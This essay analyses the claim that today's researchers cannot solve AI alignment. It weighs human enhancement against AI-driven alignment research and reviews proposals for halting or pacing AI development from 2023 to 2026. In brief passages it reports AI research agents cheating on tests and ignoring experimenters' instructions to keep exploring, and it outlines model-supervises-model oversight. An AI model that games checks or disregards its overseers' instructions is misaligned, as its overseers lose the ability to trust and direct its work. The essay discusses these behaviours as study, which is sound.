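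The paper argues that the assumption is a mistake. It claims that useful progress on automated alignment depends on building institutions that can do it well, and that the main obstacles are structural. If so, having more capable AI won't be enough to produce the alignment research needed. Relying on the short critical period then looks unwise, because organisations usually take longer than a year to build.

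The experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this argument fairly well. The agents succeeded where people had already built the tests, the rules and a system for catching cheats. Organisation among the agents seemed to help too. On sycophancy, their score fell from about 23% to 17% when they couldn't read each other's results, and from about 29% to 21% without the survey of earlier research. Each comparison used only one run per condition, so these differences may be partly luck.

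The results from Kirgis and colleagues point the other way, because judgement was the bottleneck. Their agents had money, computing power, reviewers and a clear question, and left much of what they had unused. A better institution might have forced them to keep exploring, but the agents ignored the experimenters' instruction to explore for longer.

Some barriers would remain even if AI had excellent judgement. A forum discussion, *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, raises the possibility that companies would use such systems mostly to make AI more capable. It also quotes Anthropic researchers who were trying to catalogue the concepts inside one of the company's older models and thought that finding them all would take much more computing power than training the model had. A cleverer researcher might find a method that needs less, but otherwise somebody would have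 to pay for the computers.

If the position paper is right, it undermines the case for enhancing humans as well as the case for relying on AI. Brilliant researchers, whether enhanced humans or AI systems, would still need organisations that gave them the right problems and acted on their findings.

### Are enhanced humans any safer to rely on?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject giving the problem to a smarter AI, but they would give it to smarter humans. Both plans depend on minds that don't exist yet, and people today might be unable to check their answers. A critic can reasonably ask why these problems are fatal to one plan but acceptable in the other. *If Anyone Builds It* itself presents human enhancement as a more realistic way of "passing the whole problem off to some smarter entity".

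They answer that humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people, they argue, have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and enhanced people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions, while an AI trained to sound human might have very different motives underneath. This is a strong reply, though a limited one. We have long experience of very clever people and no comparable experience with AI systems. Although some very clever people have been cruel, their intelligence hasn't generally made them indifferent to whether humanity survives.

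Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They think the risk is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, become smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. The last condition brings back some of the structural problems, since someone would have to design the institution.

The critic can respond that people enhanced far enough might not keep human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by asking for modest enhancement, which would make researchers clever enough to build an aligned superintelligence but not superintelligent themselves. But they also want people more able than Einstein or von Neumann, and we have no experience of people much cleverer than that. The plan works only if some level of enhancement would let people solve alignment without changing their motives, and we don't know whether such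 a level exists.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano imagines breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, with the smartest of the friendly people carefully running the process. He guesses that this might break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. That should reassure supporters of human enhancement, but Christiano was making a point about AI. He thinks breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is, because developers can shape training deliberately. Anyone reassured by the example should therefore be somewhat more hopeful about AI too.

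Enhanced researchers could be entirely honest and still be wrong, and research on myside bias suggests that greater intelligence might not make them much better at noticing their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone, and part of that worry applies to well-meaning people too. But enhanced researchers would have some advantages over AI systems. Their mistakes would probably look more like ours, a group of them would have more varied backgrounds than copies of one AI, and they would produce work slowly enough for other people to read much of it.

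These advantages depend on the method of enhancement. They are greatest for people who are born with unusual abilities and grow up among other people, and weaker for uploading, which Soares and Yudkowsky have also suggested. Someone could copy an uploaded person thousands of times, run the copies at high speed and alter them in ways no human brain has been altered. The copies would have begun with human motives, but they would share many of the features that make AI hard to check.

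## How does the claim lead to a call for a halt, and does the halt depend on it?

If people can rely on neither today's researchers nor AI systems to align a superintelligence, they need time to find better help. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a halt, an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI. They also want one for a simpler reason. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. The ability claim mainly affects how long the halt would have to last and what people should do in the meantime.

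### From the claim to a halt

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence that nobody has aligned would probably kill everyone.
2. Companies will build one fairly soon unless somebody stops them.
3. Today's researchers can't solve alignment, even with decades more to work on it.
4. So AI development must stop until abler researchers exist or people find some other safe route.

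The danger and the deadline are enough to justify a halt, even if today's researchers are able to solve alignment. If they needed 15 years and a superintelligence would arrive in five, somebody would still have to hold it back for ten. If they aren't able to solve it, the halt can't end in the most natural way, with them using the extra time to finish the job.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that researchers who are able enough have a 3% chance of solving alignment in each year of a halt, and researchers who aren't have a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that enhanced researchers could start work after 30 years, with a 3% chance in each year from then on. The table shows the chance that each group has found a solution by a given year.

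| Who does the research | After 2 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's researchers, if they are able enough | 6% | 60% | 78% |
| Today's researchers, if they are not | 0.2% | 3% | 5% |
| Enhanced researchers, starting in year 30 | 0% | 0% | 46% |

If today's researchers are able enough, a long halt is a good plan by itself. If they aren't, 50 years of the same research would be almost as useless as two years, and a halt is worthwhile mainly because it gives time to produce different researchers. The figure for enhanced researchers is the most uncertain because nobody knows how much enhancement would help.

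### The 2023 article in *TIME*

Yudkowsky argued for a halt in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023. An open letter released that day called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign the letter because it asked for too little. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superintelligence safe enough not to kill everyone could take "at least half that long". He said he would have backed a six-month moratorium if anyone had a six-month plan for survival.

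He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track sales of the chips used in them, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms get the same results with less computing power.

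Yudkowsky might have allowed one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet or to the point where it started talking or planning, and he would have dropped the exception at once if it complicated matters. He didn't explain the exception in the article, but in the podcast interview he recorded the next day, he said he had included it because he hoped it would help make people smarter.

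The exception is the only hint of the ability claim in the article. Elsewhere in it, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was unprepared and that preparing would take new scientific insights and a very long time. A reader could accept this and still think highly of today's researchers. But in the same year he wrote that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without enhancement.

The article's proposal for enforcement caused an uproar. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wanted the members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In notes added over the next two days, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and said he meant that members should not back down if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished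 Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent for such an airstrike.

### MIRI's aims and the order of steps

MIRI made a halt its main policy aim in the strategy it published in January 2024. It wanted governments to maintain the halt until humanity understood these systems far better, had good reason to trust that understanding, and could keep the systems away from malicious or careless people. It said a permanent ban on superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. If governments weren't ready to halt, MIRI wanted them to create an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It thought such policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

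That December, MIRI summarized its case in one sentence, arguing that people shouldn't build superintelligence because they were nowhere near ready and building it before they were ready would probably cause a catastrophe. The argument includes no claim about how clever anyone is. MIRI noted that it was much simpler and less technical than the case it used to make for its research.

Enhancement comes after the halt in Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. They write in If Anyone Builds It that making people smarter than Einstein won't save anyone from an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They also reject pursuing enhancement while AI development continues, even using today's AI to speed up the biology, because the enhanced researchers would probably still lose a race against the AI companies.

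The six-month pause would have ended on a known date, but MIRI's halt would end when people had good reason to be confident. Somebody would have to judge when that was, and according to the ability claim, people are bad at judging it. Over several decades, one group after another would probably announce that it had solved alignment, and governments would be tempted to believe one of them. A longer halt would therefore also give governments more chances to end it by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is another reason to want people with better judgement. But ordinary officials would have to reject false claims of success until those people existed, and then decide whether to trust them.

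### What enhancement would involve

Supporters of enhancement have suggested editing embryos' genes, connecting brains to computers, and uploading minds. In 2026, none of these was close to producing a person more capable than von Neumann. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's interview with The Trajectory, the commenter who works on gene editing thought scientists might be five to eight years from being able to create exceptionally intelligent people. A promising project on the missing step, turning edited cells into embryos, had stalled because nobody would provide $4 million to test its method on primates. Uploading looked further away, since scientists had only recently mapped the neurons of a fruit fly and still couldn't reproduce what its brain does. Some fertility companies already rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence, but choosing the best of a few embryos adds only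 a handful of IQ points.

Edited children would also have to grow up. If the commenter's estimate is right and the children need 25 years to become researchers, the first would start work between about 2055 and 2060. Another ten years of research would make the halt last about 40 years. Enhancing adults, which the commenter's company is also working on, would save most of that time but may not be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't experts in biotechnology, though researchers in the field have told them about some promising near-term approaches. They are confident only that enhancement deserves much more investment than it gets.

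### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, prominent people in and around the AI industry also began asking for more time, but not because they thought researchers lacked ability.

Geoffrey Irving shares many of Yudkowsky's worries. He did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit he co-founded. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 29 June, he said that governments should slow AI development now. He thought superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, although it might take 10 to 20.

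Irving thinks the leading companies' plans could work. The companies train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch for bad behaviour. But all the evidence for these methods comes from systems that are still less able than people in important ways, and he expects an abrupt change when systems become more able than their supervisors. He described a small example from about 2022. His team at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible poems about racism. Its good behaviour hadn't carried over to the new task. The failure was harmless and easy to see, but Irving fears that a superintelligence could fail in the same way.

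Irving's remedy depends on people whose intelligence hasn't been enhanced. Resolution plans to hire excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, give them AI tools, and study simplified models of the problems that arise when AI exceeds human ability. Irving would count it as a success even if they only proved that some methods can't work, because companies could then abandon those methods or slow down. He and Yudkowsky both want more time, but Irving wants it because he expects people like these to use it well, while Yudkowsky wants it largely because he expects them to fail.

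Irving thinks governments should try to get as much delay as they can. They might get only a few months, just before a company trains an especially dangerous model. The company could use the time to move staff to safety work, or it could switch to a safer method that ran two to ten times more slowly. A treaty between several countries could slow development for much longer.

A month after the interview, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, Chris Olah, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the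 tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing AI development.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that people could therefore sign without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down or how great the danger was. They did disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. The signatories were asking for something like MIRI's off switch, which people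 can support without doubting researchers' ability.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to slow down. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people used it to advance alignment. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would have to take enough time to align each one and let outside evaluators check the work. He also wanted the time to be used to run AI companies more carefully and study what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

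Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computer systems. He wrote that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good account of what more time is for, but it is much more persuasive if researchers are already close to a solution. At the 3% annual chance in the first table, two extra years would give them only about a 6% chance of solving alignment. The time could be worthwhile without a complete solution, since better tests and safeguards could also reduce the risk. Even so, Amodei must expect researchers to make much faster progress than Yudkowsky does.

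The proposals differ in length and purpose.

| Proposal | How long | What the time is for | Role of the ability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | Indefinite, perhaps 30 years or more | Learning how to build superintelligence safely | Only behind the biology exception |
| MIRI, 2024 | Until understanding has drastically changed | Research, among other things | In a footnote, as two people's view |
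| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Probably decades | Enhancing people, who then work on alignment | Central to the second step |
| Irving, 2026 | A few months to many years | More varied research, including theory | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No slowdown yet | Preparing ways to slow down later | None |
| Amodei, 2026 | A year or two | Studying and safeguarding current models | None, and he assumes today's researchers can do the work |

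### Supporting a halt without the claim

Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask people to accept enhancement before supporting a halt. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that they "can still shake hands" with readers who reject enhancement. Once the immediate danger has passed, people can argue about whether governments should subsidise or ban it.

Their offer makes sense, because someone who thinks alignment needs another 15 years of ordinary research can support a 15-year halt, and someone who thinks it needs five times as many researchers can support a halt while the field recruits them. Both must still believe that nobody will solve alignment in time without a halt. A critic such as Quintin Pope, who thinks developers could align AI using roughly the methods they already have, doesn't have this reason to support one.

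But the alliance might break up later. Suppose governments halted AI development in 2027, and twelve years later most alignment researchers said they had a solution. Supporters who had wanted time for research would want to restart. Supporters who accepted the ability claim would suspect that the researchers were fooling themselves, and would want to wait for the first enhanced children, who might only just be starting school, to grow up. The ability claim could therefore decide whether development restarted in 2039, even though it would make little difference to whether people should stop in 2027.

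### Accepting the claim but rejecting a halt

Someone could also agree that today's researchers aren't able enough and still oppose a halt, because they think nobody could enforce it or that the halt itself would be dangerous.

The political difficulty of a halt became obvious in September 2026, when the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, resisted Amodei's much milder proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries did agree to something far short of a halt, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

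Irving is more hopeful about a slowdown because the decision rests with so few people. He thinks an agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough, though he also says none of the company heads wants to hear arguments for slowing down their own company alone. A small group may find it easier to negotiate, but any member can wreck the agreement, and a 40-year halt would have to survive many changes of leader.

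A long halt is also harder to enforce than a short one, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system. Suppose, as an invented rate, that they halve it every two years. A system that would take 100,000 chips today would then take about 3,000 after ten years. That rate surely couldn't last 40 years, by which time a tenth of one chip would be enough, and banning large experiments would slow it down. But inspectors who could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips might miss one with 3,000. Governments could control a short slowdown by watching the largest data centres, but a halt lasting decades would probably require them to restrict research on algorithms too. The ability claim therefore weakens the practical case for a halt, because it implies that a halt has to be long.

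None of this shows that a halt would be undesirable if people could achieve it. Yudkowsky largely shares the pessimism about politics but asked for a halt anyway because he saw no better option. In one of his notes to the *TIME* article, he added that a halt would not need every country's consent. A coalition of nuclear powers could enforce it against a country that refused to join, although this would mean accepting the risk of war that critics object to.

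In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His reasons for opposing a stop included the risk that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits that people would lose. In his earlier essay, he mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. During a 40-year halt, many people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

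Irving accepts that a halt would mean lost benefits but thinks the loss is smaller than it looks. People have barely begun to learn how to use existing models, and he expects those models to bring enormous economic growth even if companies trained no new ones. He says people would still be getting better at using them ten years into a halt. Yudkowsky's exception for biology, if governments allowed it, would also preserve some medical benefits.

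Amodei's further reason is that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The claim about researchers' ability could therefore affect a real decision. If someone persuaded Amodei that today's researchers would fail even with a year or two more, Anthropic would apparently have to stop, although one company stopping is not a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This belief deserved a proper argument because so much depends on it.

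A long halt might also leave humanity exposed to other disasters. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's interview with The Trajectory, one reader feared that dictatorships using existing technology could spread during the halt and become impossible to overthrow. The commenter who works on gene editing replied that the world had generally become more democratic, and that AI was a much greater danger than the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt added a 0.2% chance of some other irreversible disaster each year. Two years would add 0.4%, and 40 years about 8%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should readily accept the 8% risk, but someone who puts the danger at 5% should not, even if they agree that today's researchers will never solve alignment.

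Critics also doubt that alignment researchers would make good use of a halt. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, and that alignment researchers have already done badly without advanced systems to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and the occasional toy experiment.

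This was a stronger objection before 2020 than it is now. Researchers would keep today's models during a halt, and if Amodei is right about how much they can learn from those models, they would have years of useful experiments left. Those experiments would eventually run out, and a halt would deny researchers the more capable systems that might reveal new problems. But this loss matters little to someone who accepts the ability claim, because they don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment with or without new models. They want the halt mainly to give biologists time to work.
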